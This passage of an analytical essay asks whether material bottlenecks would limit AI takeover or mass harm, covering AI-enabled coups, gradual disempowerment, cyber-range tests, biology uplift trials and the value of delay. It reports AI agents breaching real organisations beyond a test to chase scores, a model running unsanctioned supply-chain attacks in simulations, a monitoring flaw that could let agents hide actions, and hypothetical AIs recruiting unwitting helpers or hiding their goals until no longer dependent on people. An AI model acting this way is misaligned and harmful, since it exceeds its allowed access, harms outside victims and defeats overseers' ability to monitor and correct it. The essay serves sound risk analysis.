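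The study is much weaker evidence about recruiting people for a conspiracy. A helper in a takeover might have to break the law, risk prison and keep quiet for years, so an effect that mostly disappears within ten months would not be enough. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, while real targets can close the window after the first message. An AI could talk to its helpers every day, which might sustain its influence, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test repeated conversations.

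An AI could also look for the rare people who are easy to recruit. If it contacted ten million people and one in 100,000 agreed to help, it would have a hundred helpers. But almost ten million people would have refused, and any of them could report it.

The number of people who know about the plot is also a serious limit. Suppose each of them has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that nobody reports it that year is 0.99^*n* for *n* people, which is 90% for ten people, 37% for a hundred, and about one in 23,000 for a thousand.

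An AI could avoid much of this problem by not telling its helpers what their work is for, since people can't reveal a plot they don't know about. Most of the workers on the Manhattan Project did not know that they were building a bomb, and a contractor who installs servers rarely asks what they are for. However, unwitting helpers will only do work that looks legitimate, and someone may have to approve it, inspect it or pay tax on it. Money and threats have similar limits, because banks check who their customers are and a blackmailed official may go to the police.

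An AI that takes power this way is therefore limited more by its need for secrecy, continued cooperation and access to money than by factories or chips, unless it also intends to kill the people who sustain it.

### Leaders who seize power with AI

Lee's argument about unequal resources does not apply to a president or a general, who already has plenty. If brilliant scientists strengthened the leaders already in power, AI might do the same, including for leaders who want to stay in power illegally.

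*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) examines the danger of a coup aided by AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking. According to its summary, the people most likely to stage such a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and it could happen even in an established democracy.

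AI could remove an old check on power. The forum version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders. Those people can refuse. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed after three days, partly because troops would not storm the parliament building. Machines that could do the soldiers' work might carry out such an order.

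Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup easier. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to those leaders. Someone could build hard-to-detect secret loyalties into a system, so that it appeared to serve the state while serving one person. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems and use them to gain an advantage before anyone else could respond.

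*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) summarises an interview in which Davidson describes three forms a coup could take. Material limits affect them very differently.

| Form of seizure | What the plotters do | Bottlenecks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup | Take over forces that already exist | The army must first buy machines that can act without soldiers |
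| Private force | Build an AI-controlled army of their own | Factories, chips, robots and secrecy |
| Slow erosion of democracy | Use an elected office to dismantle checks and balances | Courts, elections and officials who refuse to cooperate |

Critics can fairly say that a private robot army is a distant prospect. Robots still struggle with much simpler work, and a group building an army in secret would need suppliers, land and electricity. The bottleneck argument is much weaker against the slow erosion of democracy, because elected leaders have eroded it without any AI. Leaders who used AI for this would need its help with surveillance, propaganda and paperwork, none of which requires a robot. Governments are still slow to buy and adopt software, but a leader who badly wants a system can waive the usual rules.

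A coup of this kind would leave a person in charge, at least at first, but it could lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts one has to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use other people to control it in the process. A misaligned system could then keep the power for itself. The plotter would also have provided the army and the police, which would remove the AI's disadvantage in resources.

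Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards such as independent audits for secret loyalties and rules against misuse that AI companies enforce on their own leaders. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company or official controls all of it.

### Institutions that hand over decisions bit by bit

People could also lose control without a coup or a plot. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) reviews several accounts of how this could happen. In the best-known one, which Kulveit and colleagues (2025) named "gradual disempowerment", companies give AI the work and then the decisions as it becomes better than human experts. AI-generated material comes to dominate culture, and governments run more and more of their business through AI, until institutions stop serving human interests and nobody can reverse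 the change.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies currently look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens want. Oil states are an imperfect precedent. Political scientists have long suspected that governments funded by oil are less accountable to their citizens, though they disagree about how strong the effect is.

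This route needs no secrecy, because every step is legal and most are profitable. It also doesn't require an AI with hostile goals. But slow adoption would delay it more than the other routes, since it happens only as institutions adopt AI. If hospitals, courts and ministries take decades to hand over important decisions, people will have decades to object. They will also have some leverage, such as the threat of a strike, for as long as employers need their work. Automation weakens that leverage, so people who wait for clear proof of harm might by then have lost their best means of resisting.

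Jedlička makes a different objection, that these accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. They also respond to what they expect, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. He therefore thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could disrupt society before such AI exists, which he calls a "social singularity".

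Some resistance has already appeared, including Amodei's call for a worldwide slowdown. Jedlička is probably right that people will not slide into powerlessness without a struggle. But he offers his historical examples as illustrations, not predictions, so they can't show how strong the resistance would be or who would win. He expects that AI could provoke major social conflict, which might itself be a catastrophe.

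### Asking a rival AI for help

Lee responds to several of these dangers by arguing that people would have AI on their side too. A novice can avoid a humiliating loss to a chess program by playing the moves that another copy of it recommends. Lee expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly cleverer than the cleverest people, and rival companies to catch up within months. Developers can also copy a model and change its behaviour. For Lee, the question is therefore whether the best AI could become much smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI".

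Lee estimates that the novice with a copy of the program wins about half the time, which would be frightening odds if humanity's future were at stake. But he can reply that people would also start with nearly all the resources. Slightly better advice would not make up for an attacker's lack of an army. The rival-AI defence is therefore strong, provided that the defenders' systems are nearly as good as the attacker's, that people can trust them, and that they do not fail in the same way.

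Whether the systems are comparable depends on both how many months separate the companies and how fast AI is improving. Suppose a rival is four months behind. If some measure of capability doubles every year, the rival has about 80% of the leader's capability. If it doubles every four months, the rival has half, and if it doubles every month, the rival has a sixteenth. A four-month lead could therefore be harmless today but decisive during an intelligence explosion. The bottlenecks on AI research strengthen Lee's argument here, because they would slow progress and keep the capability gap smaller.

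Trust is harder to establish, because an AI that helps defend people needs access to their networks and perhaps their weapons, which a misaligned system would try to get. People might be able to check its advice by comparing it with other systems' advice. This works for a software repair that engineers can test, but less well for a military plan that nobody can test before a war.

The checks also help much less if the systems share a fault. Suppose a government consults three AIs and each has a 10% chance of being secretly misaligned. If the faults are independent, the chance that all three are misaligned is 0.1%. If half of that 10% instead comes from a flaw in training methods that every company uses, the chance rises to about 5%, which is 50 times as high. Companies train their models in similar ways and on similar data, so some shared faults are likely, though nobody knows how many.

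Shared faults would not necessarily make the systems allies. A reader of Karnofsky's essay pointed out that two powerful AIs with slightly different goals might fail to cooperate. Karnofsky thinks there is at least a reasonable chance that AIs developed in similar ways would share goals, or would find it easier to work with each other than with people. A commenter in a discussion of *Why not wait on AI risk* quotes Hanson, who finds it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would naturally combine into one system. Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences could make agreements that people could not join, because people can't reliably reason about a superintelligence's code.

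Competition among stronger powers can protect a weaker one, but only if at least one of them gains more from helping it than from sharing what they could take from it. European powers were bitter rivals in the 1880s, but they met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming African territory, and invited no Africans. Ethiopia, however, bought weapons from several of those rivals and used them to defeat Italy in 1896.

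A rival AI also cannot remove the material limits on defence. It might find a weakness in a power company's software within minutes, but the company still has to install the fix. Critics who expect AI to spread slowly should expect defensive AI to spread slowly too, unless defenders have stronger reasons to adopt it quickly.

The defence works least well against a gradual loss of control, because there is no attacker for the second-best AI to fight. Each company's system would be doing what its owner bought it to do, and competition would give each company a reason to hand the next decision to its AI sooner.

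## Serious harm from partial capabilities

An AI that could never take over the world might still help someone kill millions of people. A takeover requires defeating everyone who resists and then staying in control, but an attacker who only wants to do enormous harm may need to succeed just once. Physical and economic limits could therefore rule out a takeover without preventing a catastrophe.

### Why mass harm may take less ability

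The argument has three premises.

1. Causing mass harm takes less ability than taking over the world.
2. Material limits may hold AI at a level that is too low for a takeover but high enough for mass harm.
3. One capable user is enough, so an attack does not have to wait for AI to spread through the economy.

The first premise is most convincing for weapons that copy themselves, because once someone has made the first copy, making more requires no industry. The 1918 influenza virus killed tens of millions of people without being manufactured, and a computer worm spreads through its victims' own computers.

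Making the first copy can be very hard, though. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had plenty of money, trained scientists and years to prepare. Its attempts at biological weapons all failed, and the nerve gas killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the cult intended. Causing mass harm may require more ability than any small group has, even if it requires less than a takeover would.

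The second premise can't be settled in general, because a limit that blocks a takeover may also block some particular attacks but not others. If people can learn laboratory work only through years of practice, that protects against home-made pathogens but not against computer attacks.

The third premise is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption. Their opponents consider biological weapons the most concrete catastrophic risk, because AI could bring about an attack without acting on its own or transforming the economy, just by lowering the skill needed to design and make a pathogen. The opponents also claim that the best models already give meaningful help of this kind, which experiments can test.

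A capable user still needs access to a capable model, and companies put safeguards on their strongest ones. Safeguards are less effective on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that open-weight models trail the best closed ones at cyberattacks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model could match the cyber skills of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by the spring of 2027.

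### Breaking into simulated networks

Physical limits matter least in cyber operations, because an attacker can do all of the work on a computer. AISI tests models' hacking ability on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. The table shows its main results from 2026.

| Simulated network | When reported | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a weakly defended company | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
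| The Last Ones | May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a well-defended company | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16. Mythos Preview failed to solve Cooling Tower in April, but a newer version solved it within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that an improvement of this size did not require a new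 model release.

AISI also estimates how long a cyber task can be, in expert working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean almost sixfold growth in a year, and the next two models did better still. The estimates for the longest tasks are uncertain because they depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

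Zero Energy was supposed to be much harder than the earlier ranges. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The earlier ranges contained a planted route for the attacker to find, but Zero Energy did not, so the models had to discover weaknesses its designers had not intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results as a rapid advance since April. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

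OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in September 2026. This is the highest level in its safety framework, and none of its earlier models had reached it. In the framework's 2025 version, that level covers, for example, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement of what the model could do. AISI's result is consistent with the rating, but it comes from a simulated company rather than a real one.

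### From a simulated company to a real power station

AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, as it usually does when it wants to know what a model is capable of. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other ways in which the test was easier than a real attack:

- Automatic protection software was running, but no security team was watching or responding.
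- One standard Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The systems had not received the latest security updates.
- The network was small and had no real users.
- A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI acknowledges the models in effect started inside the network, although they had no passwords. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether they could get in from outside.

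The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Attackers who want to cause widespread harm can choose the weakest targets, so a test against strong defences may understate the danger to less secure organisations.

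Controlling a company's computers is also a long way from causing mass harm. An attacker trying to black out a region would have to get from the office network to the machines that run the grid, understand those particular machines, damage them or keep them switched off, and repeat this at enough sites to overwhelm the repair crews. AISI's closest test to this is Cooling Tower, but it has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and nobody was defending it.

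Real attacks that used AI have so far been more modest. In late November 2026 somebody attacked the computers of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people in Britain. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, though IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that this is not the result of a completed forensic investigation. The department took several services offline, and some were still down a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. Pensions and benefits went out as normal.

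The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may come from victims getting better at recognising AI. The NCSC says the attackers exploited old weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary criminals lack. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. An increase in ordinary attacks is a serious problem, but it is not a catastrophe unless some of them reach systems that keep people alive.

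Software can have physical effects without robots. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) mentions British meat suppliers whose fridges warmed up overnight after hackers attacked software that supermarkets use. Nobody has said publicly that AI was involved, and spoiled meat is a small loss. But the attackers needed no machinery of their own, because the fridges were already connected.

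### Novices in a laboratory

Material limits matter more in biology, because a pathogen has to physically exist before it can hurt anyone. AISI reports that the best models now far outscore people with biology PhDs on written questions, but that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the help a trained researcher can give in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could make up for a lack of laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 153 people who had done little or no laboratory work, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked in a real laboratory, without human guidance, on tasks that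 represent the stages of making a virus. The virus they used was a harmless stand-in.

Only four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that is not statistically significant. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, which makes sense if people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

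This trial is the best evidence for the critics' view that tacit knowledge protects people, but it is weaker than it looks. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The result is compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it 2.6-fold.

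By other measures, the chatbots seem to have helped a little. People who had them got further through almost every stage, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, though this difference just missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the chatbots made success less likely, to 2.62.

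The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did the stages as separate exercises, and didn't have to buy materials or avoid attracting attention. But an attacker could keep practising for much longer than eight weeks.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

The chatbots may have failed to help because their advice was wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task, which began with planning on a computer and ended with work by hand. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the chatbot group as choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them finished the task, a success rate of 21% for the practical part. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had ended up using the wrong materials or method.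 Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, which puts the success rate at up to 41%.

The true figure may be lower, because people who planned well were probably also more careful in the laboratory, and those who planned badly might have failed anyway. Still, much of the failure came from planning, the part AI can improve most easily. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using those models, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

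Two other tests involved no laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports one in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In the other, the AI company Reflection asked novices to write plans with help from its own model or a rival's, and concluded in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that neither model gave material help. Reflection admits that the trial was small and its result not statistically significant. Comparing two models also can't show how much either adds to an ordinary internet search.

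Better planning can raise an attacker's chances only so far if the other steps stay hard. Suppose a group must succeed at planning, getting materials, laboratory work and releasing the pathogen, with chances of 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%. These figures are invented. Its overall chance is then

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002,

or one in 5,000. Perfect advice on planning would multiply that by five and no more.

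| Effect of AI | Chance for one group | Chance that at least one of 100 groups succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5,000 | 2% |
| Planning always succeeds | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Laboratory work also becomes four times as likely to succeed | 1 in 250 | 33% |

Critics can point out that even the best-equipped group almost certainly fails (second column), while proponents can reply that a modest improvement for each group adds up to a serious overall risk (third column). A hundred groups is probably far too many, since very few people have ever tried to cause mass death with a pathogen. The risk therefore depends as much on the number of attempts as on how much help each one gets.

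Researchers also disagree about how much practical skill an attacker needs. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, 2026) argues that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills, which makes inexperience a poor safeguard. Hong and colleagues' data partly support this view, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a task that experts had expected to be difficult. But more than nine in ten people in both groups failed to complete the core sequence.

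Experts cited in Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* ("AI makes biological weapons easier to develop") say that developing such weapons still takes some expertise and tens of thousands of dollars' worth of equipment and materials. These requirements would stop most individuals, but not an organisation.

### People who already have the skills

A trial with novices does not show how much AI helps people who already work in laboratories. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, says that AI amplifies these people's existing expertise and does not have to replace it. Some experts consider this the more immediate danger, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* ("Artificial intelligence used in experiments with dangerous viruses"). In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers had tried to use Claude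 for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins, and some had got around its restrictions. Legitimate scientists do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the cases do not prove that anyone was making a weapon.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers models that could help expert teams make new and more destructive ones. The company has applied extra safeguards against the first kind of misuse since May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that a model had reached an earlier version of CB-1. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

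These statements are compatible with Hong and colleagues' result, because a model could greatly help a virologist even if it is of little use to a beginner. They also weaken the tacit-knowledge argument, since a virologist already has the practical skill. However, Anthropic is judging its own product, and a finding that a model "could help" is much less direct evidence than a count of people who succeeded in a laboratory.

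### Agents that attacked real systems

AI agents also attacked real organisations in 2026 without anyone asking them to. The best-known case began in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an investigation by METR, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. About a week after the attack, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

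Hugging Face was one of several victims. Anthropic found that its models had breached three organisations during tests with faulty settings. Developers' agents also reached Australia's Medicare portal without authorisation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) refers to incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI's own test runs, in which models were told only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and went beyond it. Some attacked real targets outside the test.

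AISI then checked whether a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, would do the same in a setting where it could do no damage. Another AI simulated everything the model saw, and the filters that normally block cyberattacks were off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that the model carried out attacks of this kind in 29.2% of the simulations. AISI also found that it misbehaved more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

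The real incidents took up companies' time and exposed their systems, but nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damaged machinery. They show that large numbers of AI agents can act against other people's interests without robots or factories, but not that the agents could have caused a catastrophe or were trying to gain power. The agents were taking tests that rewarded breaking into systems, and METR's account of their motive suggests that they were trying to get a better score.

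There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, bought materials for one or made a pathogen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. An agent can reach another company's server in seconds, but to make a biological virus it would need a laboratory and a person or machine to do the work.

### Whether defenders can keep up

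Critics reply that defenders have AI too. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, for example, describes how AISI used frontier models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own systems. Defenders also have some natural advantages. They can inspect their own software, permanently repair the flaws they find, and build several layers of protection, so that an intruder who gets past the first may set off an alarm at the second.

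Haigh advises organisations to deal with weaknesses in important systems within hours, not days, and concedes that most of his advice is old. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents in large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing. Ordinary precautions would stop many AI-assisted attacks, but organisations have had years to take those precautions and often haven't.

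Biological defence is even more exposed to bottlenecks. A pathogen copies itself, while a vaccine must be tested, manufactured and distributed, and AI can speed up its design much more than its manufacture. Governments are therefore trying to stop attacks earlier. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, and that RAND recommends combining several safeguards, including limits on access and screening of materials. The United States introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in 2026. Such controls deliberately preserve a material bottleneck, and they work against an attacker however good the AI's advice is.

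### Whether the damage would last

Another reply is that infrastructure is easier to disrupt than to destroy. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. During the attack on the British benefits department, payments continued while the websites were down. To cause mass deaths, an attacker would have to keep essential services from recovering for weeks while people who know the equipment and can reach it worked to restore them.

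This argument is strong for attacks on one company or one grid, but weaker if many systems fail together, because repair crews and spare parts are limited. The US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that discoveries by AI companies, along with possible advances in quantum computing, threaten the encryption that protects banks and national infrastructure, CBS News reports. A flaw in widely used encryption would expose very many organisations at once, and they would all compete for the same engineers. Nobody has shown that an attacker could use such a flaw to cause mass deaths, but the Ukrainian example does not rule it out.

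Deaths from a biological attack are irreversible, unlike damage to an electrical transformer, which engineers can replace. This holds even if isolated communities escape the disease, as RAND suggests they might.

### Misuse and takeover

Critics also object, correctly, that a person misusing AI is a different problem from an AI seizing power. If a chatbot helped a terrorist make a weapon, that would not show that AI systems have goals of their own. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing what they want. Very few of these actors want to kill millions of people.

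The distinction does not help someone who argues that material limits make advanced AI safe. To rule out misuse as well as takeover, they would have to show that some limit blocks the attack itself. Limits such as access to materials and practical skill are good candidates in biology, while in cyber operations the main obstacles are defenders and the difficulty of doing lasting damage.

The two dangers can also be connected, because a system with limited abilities might gain power by weakening everyone else, as the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story does with its pandemic. This would be very risky for the system if it still depended on people.

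## Whether delay makes the outcome safer

Most bottleneck arguments, if sound, show that AI would gain dangerous power later than proponents expect. Critics tend to find this reassuring. How reassuring it should be depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do in the meantime.

### A simple model of delay

Suppose researchers are looking for a reliable way to stop powerful AI from acting against people, and that their chance of finding one is the same every year. Call that yearly chance *s*. The chance that they are still looking after *d* years is then about

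e^(−*sd*).

| Length of the delay | Still unsolved if *s* is 1% | If *s* is 5% | If *s* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 99.9% | 99% | 98% |
| Two years | 98% | 90% | 67% |
| Ten years | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| Thirty years | 74% | 22% | 0.2% |

A ten-year delay would remove most of the danger in the last column but very little in the first. Nobody knows which column is closest to the truth. The result depends only on *s* multiplied by *d*, so doubling the yearly chance of success has the same effect as doubling the delay. A critic who shows that robots and factories will take ten years has estimated *d*, but still needs a reason to think *s* is high.

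The model is also optimistic, because it assumes a solution exists. If there is a 30% chance that none does, ten years at an *s* of 20% leaves a 39% chance of failure instead of 14%.

The yearly chance probably also depends on the kind of delay. A chip shortage that postpones very capable AI leaves researchers with only weaker systems to study. A shortage of robots and factories causes a delay after the capable AI exists, so researchers could test the dangerous system itself while it still depended on people for electricity, which should make their work easier. But the system could already persuade people and break into computers, so it could do harm during those years.

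### Seeing the danger in time

Mines, chip factories and power stations take years to build and are visible in satellite images, so an AI that needed new ones could not build them quickly or in secret. Cotra suggests in Planned Obsolescence that a system trying to take over soon would first have to become less dependent on humans, and that people could watch for signs of this. She doesn't list the signs, and some obvious candidates, such as purchases of spare chips, would look like ordinary business.

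In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have "many points of leverage" because they think the risks arise at deployment. They also planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, into an early-warning system for agents capable enough to transform particular fields.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that the risks can begin before deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and the OpenAI system that got onto the internet in September was a research model. No customer was using either, so a check at release would have come too late. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei's latest proposals would have companies assess risks earlier, before each new training run and before they use a model internally.

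Delay could also give researchers time to learn whether the danger is real. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. If AI is similar, even a few years of research could be very valuable. But a misaligned AI, unlike an asteroid, might behave differently when observed, which would make the risk harder to measure.

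### An AI that waits

If a misaligned AI behaved well until it no longer needed people, people would probably take each year of good behaviour as evidence that it was safe and give it more access.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the worry that a superintelligence "will bide its time", but they regard deception as "a mere engineering problem". They argue that developers can examine the inside of a system, that better AI also makes deception easier to detect, and that many defences can be placed outside the AI.

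They could add that waiting is risky for the AI. If developers had a 10% chance each year of discovering its real goals, it would have only about a 35% chance of staying hidden for ten years. Companies also replace their models often, so an AI with a ten-year plan would have to pass its goals on to many successors. Passing them on gets easier as AI does more of the work of building the next model.

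Amodei is trying to slow the use of new AI models to develop later ones. Anthropic now bars a newly trained frontier model from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. A few months of study might expose a clumsy deception, but that seems short for catching a system that could hide its aims for years.

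The 10% figure is invented, and against a superintelligence the true figure could be close to zero. Monitoring has had gaps even with today's systems. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed OpenAI's internal system and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A long delay favours people only if they get better at inspecting AI faster than AI gets better at hiding, and nobody has a good way to compare the two rates.

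### Using the time to build defences

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to use the available time to build resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They sort resilience measures into four groups.

| Measures | Examples | Narayanan and Kapoor's view if AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Still helpful |
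| Building the capacity to respond | Research funding, technical experts in government, transparency rules | Still helpful |
| Specific defences | Early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, incentives for defenders to adopt AI | Still helpful |
| Spreading AI and its oversight more widely | Open models, more competition, several regulators | Might make it harder to control |

They recommend the last group cautiously and say policymakers should be ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult with open models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

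*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, rejects nonproliferation, which means limiting the number of people who can obtain powerful AI. Many organisations already know how to train capable models, the cost keeps falling, and one leak could defeat the whole policy. The paper argues that controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas AI has no such physical bottleneck. It concludes that restrictions would delay the spread of powerful AI by a few months at most, and that the urgent task is to prepare for what comes after. Its authors also expect AI to be adopted slowly, and the two views are compatible because copying a model is much easier than reorganising a hospital around it.

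Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the computer worm. When worms began to spread online, the defences that worked were better testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. They admit that the transition was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also concede that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology.

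That concession matters for the value of delay because schools, hospitals and power companies do have to go through it, so slow adoption can hold back defenders more than attackers. oliviahelens, who thinks AI is far from normal, also warns against slowing down defensive work while adversaries speed up. In a small example from October, OpenAI disclosed a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying fault in February without knowing that it was dangerous, but they did not release a new version at the time, so users remained exposed for months after the fix was written.

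Governments haven't invested much in resilience so far. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is because it requires many agencies and organisations to work together, which the US federal government does badly, while restricting a few AI companies takes only one decision by the president. If governments carried out their programme, it would help against accidents and misuse, but it would do less against a patient AI that people had trusted to run some of the defences.

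### The incentive to remove each bottleneck

Companies can profit by removing the bottlenecks that critics rely on, which would shorten the delay without any secret work by an AI.

Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI can do the work. She says the industry is lightly regulated and open to new technology, and AI companies can take over the work of suppliers that move too slowly. She also expects that if the necessary abilities take several more years to arrive, earlier AI systems will already be running much of the supply chain, and the newest ones will be adopted quickly. If so, the years of slow adoption would overlap with the years of slow research, and critics can't simply add them together.

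Her estimate is a guess, as she more or less acknowledges by calling the subject an open research problem. Her reasons apply much better to AI companies and chip designers than to mines and electricity grids. If she is right, though, the two-year row of the first table is the relevant one, rather than the ten-year row.

Binder argues that governments would find it hard to keep a ban on the robots in place. If one American state banned them, the factories would go to the state next door. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from going ahead. "Someone would say yes," he writes. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, so a country that hesitated could fall far behind.

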